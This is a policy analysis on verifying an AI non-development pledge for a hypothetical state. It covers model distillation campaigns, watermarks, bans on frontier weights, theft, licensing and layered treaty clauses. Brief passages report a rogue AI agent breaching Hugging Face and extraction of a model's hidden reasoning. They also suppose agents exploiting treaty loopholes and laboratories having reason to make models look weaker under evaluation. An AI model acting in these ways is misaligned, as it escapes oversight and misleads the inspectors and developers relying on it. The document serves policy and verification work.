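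Many of the requests looked harmless on their own. Anthropic became suspicious because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts. It attributed the campaigns to particular laboratories using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Resellers made this harder. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers.

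Also in February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the figure for Alibaba was 151 million queries (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*). That month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), named six companies and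 described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that the company hides from customers. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

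China's commerce ministry said that American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in September. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's request for comment.

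Even if every attribution is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. Breaking a company's terms of service is also different from breaching a treaty, and companies disagree about which uses of a rival's outputs are normal practice.

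The main difficulty for a non-development pledge is that the accuser may both compete with the accused and hold the evidence. The state could help by registering its official accounts and naming the resellers it uses. The partners could require their companies to keep the relevant records for a fixed period and show them to a small panel chosen by both sides. The panel's access would need strict limits, because the same records contain questions asked by the state's doctors and diplomats.

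Developers' defences against distillation can also affect honest customers. OpenAI has banned thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a filter wrongly flagged a hospital's research project as distillation, the hospital's staff might receive worse answers without knowing it. A pledging state should ask for notice and a quick appeal before a supplier degrades a registered account's answers.

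Hiding a model's reasoning is less drastic and seems to work better with newer models. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong. With the reasoning hidden, the state's ministries would be less able to supervise the models they rent.

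### Audits of the data and the student

Inspectors can also start from the student model and do a data audit, checking where each part of the laboratory's training text came from. The MIRI draft already gives the regime supervised access to the data for runs above 10²² FLOP, but most of the distillation runs described here are smaller. A pledge should therefore require a record of the data's origin for every run that uses another model's outputs, whatever its size.

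Inspectors who doubt the record could repeat the training on the declared data. If the laboratory had left out a set of distilled answers, the repeated run should produce a different model. That would reveal the false declaration, but not which model had supplied the answers. A model's output is weaker evidence. Soon after its release, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which could have come from deliberate distillation or from ChatGPT conversations on the web.

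A watermark would give inspectors something more definite to look for. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each token, and the teacher slightly favours one half. Unmarked text contains about 50% favoured tokens. If marked text contains 60%, a 1,000-token passage will have about 600 of them, more than six standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance.

A student trained on marked text can pick up a faint version of the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) detected this with high confidence when testers had the student's weights, even if only 5% of the training text was marked. If the student favoured the chosen half just 51% of the time, inspectors would need about 62,500 tokens of its output to detect the preference at five standard deviations.

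The watermark test works only if the developer was marking its text when the model generated it and will share the key or run the test itself. Arithmetic and short factual answers leave little room for a watermark, and editing and further training weaken it. A laboratory can also pick up marked text innocently from the web, so a positive result doesn't show who collected the text or why. A negative result shows even less, because the teacher model may never have had a watermark, as will often be the case with open-weight models that the laboratory runs on its own chips.

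## A ban on holding frontier model weights

Limits on training don't apply to a laboratory that gets a frontier model's weights, because it has the original model and doesn't need to train anything, whereas a laboratory that distils the model still has to train a student. The invented state could download such weights from a developer that publishes them, receive them under a licence, or steal them.

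A pledge could forbid the state from acquiring frontier model weights, or only forbid its ministries and armed forces from using them. It could also let the state hold the weights if it reports them, keeps them at monitored sites or deletes them by a certain date. The right choice depends on how the weights reach the state and on what outsiders can check.

### What outsiders can see

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. The table shows this size for a model with a trillion parameters. Storing each parameter in fewer bits usually slightly reduces the model's quality. The copying times assume a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have. The last column counts only the memory needed to hold the weights.

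| Bits per parameter | File size | Time to copy | H100s needed to load it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 25 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 7 |

An engineer with a fast portable drive could copy the 8-bit version in about 17 minutes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression makes weights easier to steal. A drive with a frontier model on it looks like any other drive and uses no more power, so neither satellites nor power meters can find it.

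The chips that run the model are easier to find, at least if the state runs it at scale. If ten million people each use 20,000 tokens a day, including the model's hidden reasoning, the service must process about 2.3 million tokens a second. Assuming one H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second, that takes about 2,300 chips on average and more at busy hours. That average is almost half of the state's stock, and inspectors with a chip register would see what those chips were doing.

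A small group of users needs far less hardware. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, have enough memory for the 8-bit version. At the same speed, they would produce 16,000 tokens a second, enough for an intelligence unit to run 320 hacking agents at 50 tokens a second each.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work. Inspectors could never prove that a state had no copy of the weights, though they might prove that it had broken a ban on possession, for example if a defector led them to the file.

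### Weights that anyone can download

Whether a ban on frontier weights covers open-weight models depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* give estimates of this gap from 2026.

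| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability index, average since January | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The gap is larger on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public ones. But every estimate is below twelve months. A pledge that banned holding any model less than a year behind the best public one would therefore cover the leading open-weight models, while a three-month threshold might cover none of them.

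The partners have reasons to want the stricter version. Toh and Jain point out that once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can no longer monitor that copy, update its safeguards or withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in one test, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

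A country could hardly enforce such a ban. The developers are mostly abroad, and the files are on servers all over the world. Toh and Jain note that public repositories host millions of models, many of them altered copies of far fewer originals, so blocking the original download page would achieve little. The government would have to monitor its citizens' internet traffic and search their disks. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict large modifications of public models but not the use of those models. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a pledge could leave out private downloads for the same reason.

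The state could keep a narrower promise not to let its own ministries use certain open-weight models. Governments already give such orders, as Australia did in February 2025 when it told its agencies to remove all DeepSeek products from their systems. Such an order applies to people the government employs and can audit, but outsiders would still have trouble checking what an intelligence service does.

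Even this narrower ban could weaken the state's defences. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. A pledging state's cybersecurity agency could easily face the same problem.

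The partners have more influence over what developers publish than over who downloads it. If the leading countries don't want other states to hold models above a certain level, they have to stop their own companies from releasing them. US policy on this has been unsettled. According to Toh and Jain, a 2024 government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. But *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that Washington was considering a ban. An American ban alone would not affect Chinese developers, who make the strongest open-weight models.

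For this route, the pledge should therefore let the state hold and use the weights but forbid it from publishing frontier weights itself. Ministries could report which open-weight models they run on declared clusters. The pledge needs a procedure for a release that suddenly closes the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. For instance, the regime could have 30 days to decide that ministries may run the new model only at monitored sites, though it could not recall copies downloaded in the meantime.

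### Weights supplied under licence

A developer that licenses its weights to the state signs a contract, delivers a file and may need an export permit from its own government. These steps leave records outside the state's control, so a ban on licensed transfers is much easier to enforce than a ban on downloads. The pledge can also bind both the supplier and the recipient, as the NPT does by forbidding nuclear powers to transfer weapons and other parties to receive them. If the invented state concealed a transfer, its partners could still learn of it from the supplier.

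An outright ban would make the state entirely dependent on models that run abroad. A compromise is to allow licensed weights only in encrypted form at a monitored site, with the developer keeping the key. Hospitals could then keep using the model if the connection to other countries failed, but not if the developer switched it off.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the US research organisation RAND, proposes a possible design for such a site. The purpose-built data centre would run trained models and protect the weights even from the most capable states. It would be divided into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction.

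In this case, however, the invented state is the party that might steal the weights, and it would own the land, supply the electricity and employ the guards. The regime would need its own staff at the site, or would have to put the site in a third country and guarantee the state's access to it.

Limiting a site's outgoing bandwidth is a simple extra protection, because answers take up much less space than weights. If a token of text takes about four bytes, a site with 16 chips producing 16,000 tokens a second needs to send only 64 kilobytes a second. Sending out a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about six months. But the national service described above would send about 9 megabytes a second, which is fast enough to send out the same weights in 30 hours. Compressing the weights would shorten both times. At a large site, inspectors would therefore have to check what data the connection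 carries as well as how much.

Inspectors also need to know that the site is running the licensed model and not another under the same name. They could record a sample of questions and answers, put the same questions to a reference copy on a computer both sides trust, and compare the answers. The answers may not match exactly even if the model is the same, because small rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic can change a word. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control for this, but much of the technology they discuss still has to be built.

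Licensed weights can leak as well. In January 2024 an employee of a company with early access to a model from the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed copy, which soon spread online. The pledge could limit the number of copies, require a list of everyone with access to them, and give the state a day or two to report a leak.

### Stolen weights

In a RAND report on securing model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) defined five security levels for AI developers. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

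Few if any developers could stop a determined state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an early version of a standard for level 5, came out only in May. *Security*, an undated talk, estimated that most leading developers had just finished level 2 or were reaching level 3, and that some were perhaps starting on level 4. This was the speaker's guess, since companies do not publish their levels. If it is roughly right, the invented state's intelligence service could succeed without being among the best in the world.

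The service might also attack a company that runs models for others. Fireworks AI, an American company that does this for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In one, intruders used internal credentials to enter customer accounts, and the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of them, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the other, they reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Investigators attributed the breach of customer accounts to a criminal group that works for money.

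An incomplete model is worth less than a finished one, but a group like this could one day have frontier weights to sell. If the invented state's intelligence service bought them through a broker, a pledge that banned only stealing would not cover the purchase. Many countries make handling stolen goods a separate offence for the same reason. The pledge should forbid the state to steal weights, to pay others to steal them, and to accept weights if it knows, or has good reason to believe, that the developer did not authorise the transfer.

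The ban on knowingly receiving weights would also be easier to enforce, because the partners would not need to identify the thief. It is often hard to prove who broke into a computer, and Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the breach through its cloud provider. But if inspectors find a closed model on a ministry's server and the developer never supplied it, the ministry has to explain how it got there.

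A state will sometimes have an innocent explanation for holding frontier weights. Its police might seize a criminal's server and find stolen weights on it, or an AI agent might copy weights onto a state machine without orders. Udinmwen described the intruder at Hugging Face as a rogue OpenAI agent, so the second case is no longer far-fetched. The pledge could allow the state to keep such a file for a short time if it reports the find within, say, three days, disconnects the machine from all networks, and lets the developer and the regime examine it. If an official ran the model before taking these steps, the state would be in breach.

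Thieves may also publish what they steal. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. After a leak like that, the state cannot stop its citizens from downloading the weights, but it can still keep them off government computers, so the ban on knowing receipt should still apply to its own agencies.

A ban on weights does not cover the methods used to train them. According to a second RAND report, algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train a strong model, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents. If the state stole a developer's training method, it would hold no forbidden weights. But it would still need to train a model, and the limits on training would apply.

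### Which weights the ban covers

The regime could publish a list of forbidden models. The laboratory's director could check it in a minute, but the regime would have to update it with every major release, and listing a secret model would reveal that it exists. The list would also have to cover altered versions, which often circulate under new names. Toh and Jain describe how people repeatedly modify, combine and upload models until a model's origin is difficult to trace.

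Inspectors can avoid the problem of names by using a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the whole file. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, but changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different one, and so does converting the model from 16 bits to 8. Fingerprints are therefore good for confirming that a declared file is unchanged but nearly useless for finding a disguised one. Inspectors who have both the suspect file and the original can compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a close match is strong evidence that one model came from the other. The original developer would have to supply its weights for the comparison, ideally on a machine from which neither side could copy them.

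A rule based on origin would ban a state from holding any weights that the developer has neither published nor licensed to it. The rule works well against theft because nobody has to measure how capable the model is. On its own, it does nothing about a frontier model that the developer gives away.

The US government tried a definition based on training computation. In January 2025 a Commerce Department rule created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. The category excluded models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

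Excluding published weights avoids a ban that nobody could enforce, but it also means that a single release can end control of a model everywhere. A pledge that copies the exclusion should apply it only if the developer published the weights. Otherwise, a thief could legalise a stolen model by posting it online. There is also reason to write the definition into the pledge rather than refer to a national regulation, which one government can withdraw, as the US did with its rule.

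Training compute is a poor way to tell whether a file that inspectors have found contains a frontier model, because the file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 5 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training it on 50 trillion takes ten times as much, but the two files are the same size. Inspectors would need the developer's records, which someone who stole the weights is unlikely to have.

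Inspectors could instead test what the model can do. Testing works better here than for a planned training run because the model already exists. Inspectors would still need to obtain the file containing its weights and then bring out the model's full abilities.

The suitable method depends on how the state obtains the weights. For stolen weights, the pledge can define the ban by where the weights came from, using comparisons of the weights as evidence. For licensed weights, it can list each approved model with the fingerprint of the delivered file. For open-weight models, a capability test would be used to determine which ones ministries may run only at monitored sites.

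### Deleting a model

The pledge might require the state to delete weights when a licence ends or after inspectors find a forbidden copy. Inspectors can watch an engineer wipe or shred a drive, but this proves only that one copy is gone. Destruction is easier to verify under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a demolished factory cannot be restored from a backup. The convention's members declared 97 production facilities, and Scher and colleagues note that most of them have been verifiably destroyed.

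Even an honest state could overlook backups of the weights. A ministry's computers may copy every file to another building each night and keep the copies for a year. The pledge should give the state enough time, perhaps 90 days, to find and delete these copies and any altered versions of the model. A named official could then sign a statement that no copies remain. Any copy that turned up later would be evidence of a breach, and engineers who knew about it could report a specific violation.

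Deletion is most reliable if the state never had a readable copy. When a licence for an encrypted model ends, the developer destroys the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted file useless, including forgotten backups. This works only if nobody extracted the unencrypted weights while the model was running, which is another reason to keep licensed models at monitored sites from the first day.

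## Combining the definitions in one clause

The invented state could still distill a foreign model under a ban on holding stolen weights, and could still rent chips abroad under a ban on distillation. Drafters who want to cover all these routes have to combine several rules. The combined clause will take more work to check than any single rule and will create more room for dispute.

### Seven acts under six definitions

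A comparison needs one fixed wording for each definition:

- Training limit: the state may not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere.
- Chip limit: the state must keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory at a declared site.
- Capability limit: the state may not train a model that completes four-hour software tasks at least half the time.
- Further-training cap: the state may not use more than 10²³ FLOP in total to train an existing model further.
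- Distillation ban: the state may not train a model on answers, probabilities or grades that anyone obtained from a frontier model for that purpose.
- Weights ban: the state may not hold weights that the developer has neither published nor licensed to it.

The table shows what each rule forbids, assuming that the state uses declared chips at home and that inspectors know everything it does. It therefore leaves out what inspectors could detect.

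| Act | Training limit | Chip limit | Capability limit | Further-training cap | Distillation ban | Weights ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new general model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Improve a leading open-weight model with 5 × 10²² FLOP | Unclear | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Train a small student on a foreign frontier model's answers | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
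| Run stolen frontier weights | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Train a new model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a rented foreign cloud | Forbidden | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Run 5,000 agents on a released model to do AI research | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted |
| Train a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

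The training limit forbids more of these acts than any other definition does. It forbids both the run on the foreign cloud and the weather model, which can't write code or help anyone build a weapon. The capability limit permits the weather model, but nobody can tell whether it forbids the cloud run until somebody tests the resulting model.

The answers also differ for the open-weight model. The further-training cap permits the work, which uses only half the allowance. The training limit may or may not apply, depending on whether an improved model counts as a new one. Under the capability limit, the answer may depend on how good the model was before the laboratory trained it further. At METR's estimated pace of progress, a model six months behind the best public ones would manage tasks of about 8.5 hours, so even teaching it the national language would breach a four-hour limit. A model ten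 months behind would manage just under four hours. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail range from four to ten months, so the director would have to test the model to know where it falls.

Only the distillation ban forbids the student model, and only the weights ban forbids running the stolen model. Distillation and theft are probably the state's cheapest ways to get close to the frontier.

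No definition clearly forbids the research agents. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second and each chip 1,000, 5,000 agents need about 250 chips, a twentieth of the state's stock. The distillation ban would cover grades that the agents give to another model's answers during its training, but not training code that they write. Scher and colleagues could leave inference mostly unrestricted because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. A pledge could not safely rely on that judgement after Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 about its AI-research threshold.

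The chip limit permits all seven acts because it regulates only where the state keeps its chips. It still belongs in the pledge, since inspectors need the chip register to enforce most of the other rules.

### A presumption and a power to designate

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with a judgement about capabilities. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, text as amended to July 2026), a general-purpose model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities".

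A developer that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows it to argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, who can submit benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe. This rule would suit a pledge, since a state could remove a model's safeguards after the decision.

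The weather model would not need this procedure in the EU. The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They give a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules. Inspectors could apply the same test before a run by checking that the training data contain only weather measurements and no text. But the test would probably also exempt a large model trained only on DNA sequences, which might worry the partners more than a chatbot would.

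The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds the model's autonomy, its tools and the number of its users. This power matters most for distillation, because the guidelines do not require a developer to count the computation that went into a teacher model. Most student models therefore stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission could reach them only by designation.

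The rules on timing are worth copying. When the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the extra duties begin once the developer learns of the decision. If the developer failed to give a required notification, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A pledge could likewise make designation apply only to future conduct, so that the state would not be in breach for training that was lawful at the time. A concealed run above the limit would still be a breach from the start.

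A pledge would have to depart from the EU model in two ways. First, an EU developer that contests the presumption must carry out the extra duties while it waits for a decision, but it can keep training. A pledging state should not train the model until the panel hearing its arguments has decided, because a finished model is hard to take back. Second, the EU standard changes over time, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones and the Commission does not read that as a fixed level of ability. A developer that could not rebut the presumption for a model in 2026 might easily do so for the same model in 2029. Partners who fear a certain level of danger would therefore need to give the panel a fixed ceiling on ability as well.

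Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Under a presumption with a power to designate, the state has to show that a model above the size limit is not a frontier model, and the regime has to show that a model below the limit is one.

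### Limits joined to methods and exemptions

Scher and colleagues rely more on fixed numerical limits than the EU does. They combine these limits with a list of approved methods, exemptions for safe uses, and a fast procedure for changing the numbers.

The approved list matters most for the research agents. If they discovered a way to train models with an eighth of the computation, the laboratory's lawful run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model that previously required 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. The numerical limit alone would allow this, but under the approved list the laboratory could not use the discovery in the run until the regime accepted it.

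The regime may exempt a project by letting it exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or by presuming approval if it falls between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The weather model would need the first kind of exemption. The draft's article on research lists climate modelling among the work it encourages, but the article on training does not mention it, so the state would have to request the exemption. The head of the technical body decides whether an activity is safe, and the United States or China can veto the decision.

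The same official's emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. If the Council did not approve a cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the laboratory would have to postpone its national-language model by a month, which is bearable. The draft doesn't expressly rule out reissuing the same emergency change on the thirty-first day, so a pledge should forbid it.

The regime may also test models states have trained within the limits, and use the results to decide whether to revise them. A laboratory that did unusually well with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore provide evidence for lowering the limit, which gives it a reason to make its models look worse than they are.

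### A layered clause

A clause for the invented state could use the EU's presumption and designation together with the MIRI draft's numbers and approved methods. In plain words, it might read:

1. **Training.** The state will not train a new general-purpose model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP in total to train an existing one further. This applies at home and abroad, alone or with others. The state may ask a panel to find that a larger run would not produce a frontier model, and will not start the run until the panel agrees.
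2. **Methods.** In runs above 10²² FLOP, the state will use only methods on the approved list.
3. **Distillation.** The state will not train any model on outputs that anyone obtained from a frontier model for that purpose, unless the panel has approved the project.
4. **Weights.** The state will not hold weights that the developer has neither published nor licensed to it, and will keep licensed frontier weights at monitored sites.
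5. **Designation.** The panel may designate a model, or an automated research project, that stays within these limits but brings the state close to the frontier. The state will then stop further training and run the model or project only at monitored sites.
6. **Declarations.** The state will declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and record every training run, with its data and the resulting weights.

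The clause would use the EU's definition of "general-purpose", so the weather model would be lawful without an exemption. Under the paragraph on training, only the 10²³ cap would apply to existing models, which settles the unclear case in the table. The state would have to impose the same rules on everyone in its jurisdiction.

| Layer | What it catches | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The run on the foreign cloud | Better results from the same computation, and heavy use of a model after training |
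| Methods | A large run that uses the agents' discoveries | Runs below 10²² FLOP |
| Distillation | The student of the foreign model | A student trained on frontier text from the open web |
| Weights | Running the stolen model | A strong model that its developer publishes |
| Designation | A new or improved model that proves unexpectedly capable, or a very large group of research agents | Anything the panel doesn't know about |
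| Declarations | Hidden clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Smaller sites |

The new model and the improved open-weight model would normally stay lawful, although inspectors would have to approve the methods used in both runs. The research agents could continue until the panel intervened. The laboratory could test the agents' discoveries in any number of runs below 10²² FLOP, and the best results would improve with each discovery.

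*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states restrain the agents another way, by deploying ones designed to obey instructions except where obeying would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse to set up a forbidden run even if the laboratory's director ordered it. This could work for a licensed model at a monitored site, where the state can't alter the weights, but not for an open-weight model, because the laboratory could train the refusals away at little cost.

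More prohibitions would not help the partners find a stolen model running on 16 undeclared chips.

### What the layers cost

Inspectors would need different evidence for each layer: chip logs for the training limits, code for the approved methods, data records for distillation, file comparisons for weights, and test results for designation. The lower limits also cover more people, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to make enforcement more expensive. In the invented state, a university with 100 H100s would need almost four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 12 days to reach 10²³. A company with 16 H100s could train a student model like DeepSeek's in a little over a day. Inspectors enforcing only the training limit could concentrate on the national laboratory and foreign clouds, but the layered clause would require records from every university and company that trains models.

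Combining more definitions also leads to more disputes. Suppose the definitions based on training, methods, distillation, weights and designation are each clear for 95% of projects, and that doubts about one are unrelated to doubts about the others. Then all five would be clear for only about 77% of projects.

In the MIRI draft, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the Executive Council may decide. This speed is sensible in a field that changes so quickly, but initially only the United States and China would judge the case, and their companies may compete with the accused laboratory. In the EU, a developer that contests its classification gets a draft of any rejection, a chance to reply, access to its file and written reasons. A pledging state should ask for at least these protections, and for a panel that both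 sides choose.

The state's biggest worry is probably that others could tighten its obligations. Under the MIRI draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council's members agree. Other parties may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council does not have to adopt anything they suggest. Either the United States or China could also block a proposal to relax a limit that proved too strict.

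A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. If it withdrew, the invented state would lose nearly all of its 5,000 chips, including those its hospitals use, so it would have to accept almost any new limit.

The partners have a reason to want this power because a limit that nobody can change quickly may be useless after a single discovery. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Heim and Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Amendments that each state had to ratify could not be made that often.

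Several safeguards would make fast changes easier to accept. The clause could set a floor, such as 10²² FLOP, below which the partners cannot lower the training limits without the state's consent. A new limit would not apply to models the state had already trained. If a lower limit stopped a project that was lawful when the state signed, the clause could require the partners to give the state access to an equivalent model, so that they share the burden of the change.

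### The case for one simple rule

A one-sentence pledge might work better than the combined definitions: the state will not conduct any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, anywhere, for any purpose. The training limit in the table, which is almost the same rule, clearly settles six of the seven acts, compared with three for the capability limit. The laboratory's director could apply the one-sentence pledge without a lawyer, and a parliament could understand what it was ratifying.

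The simple rule also protects the state. No panel could prohibit a model that falls within the numerical limit, and the leading countries could not tighten the pledge by reinterpreting it. Inspectors would have less reason to read the state's code and data. If they did find a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the partners could hardly disagree about whether it was a breach, which would make it easier for them to respond together.

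Exemptions weaken that clarity. Once weather models are exempt, inspectors have to check that every large training run described as a weather model really is one. Under a flat ban, the state couldn't train a large weather model of its own, but it could use a foreign one. A longer clause also gives anyone trying to cheat more wording to exploit. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty whether or not a state orders them to.

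The simple rule, which limits only training, permits both a student model distilled from a frontier model and a stolen model. Its supporters can answer that developers' terms of service already restrict distillation and criminal law already punishes theft. But a developer has little chance of enforcing its terms against a foreign government, and a state would not lose its benefits under the pledge for breaking them. A limit on training alone would leave out the most likely breach by a country that can't afford a frontier training run but can easily afford a student model.

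The drafters could still keep the treaty itself short. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. The pledge could likewise state the prohibitions on training, distillation and unauthorised weights in a few sentences and put the numbers, the approved methods and the panel's procedures in an annex.

The two sides could also introduce the layers gradually, beginning with the training limit and the chip register. The state would get some of the promised chips and model access at that point, and the rest when it accepted the rules on distillation and weights. The partners would then not be providing everything in exchange for a promise that still allowed the cheapest ways to obtain frontier AI.
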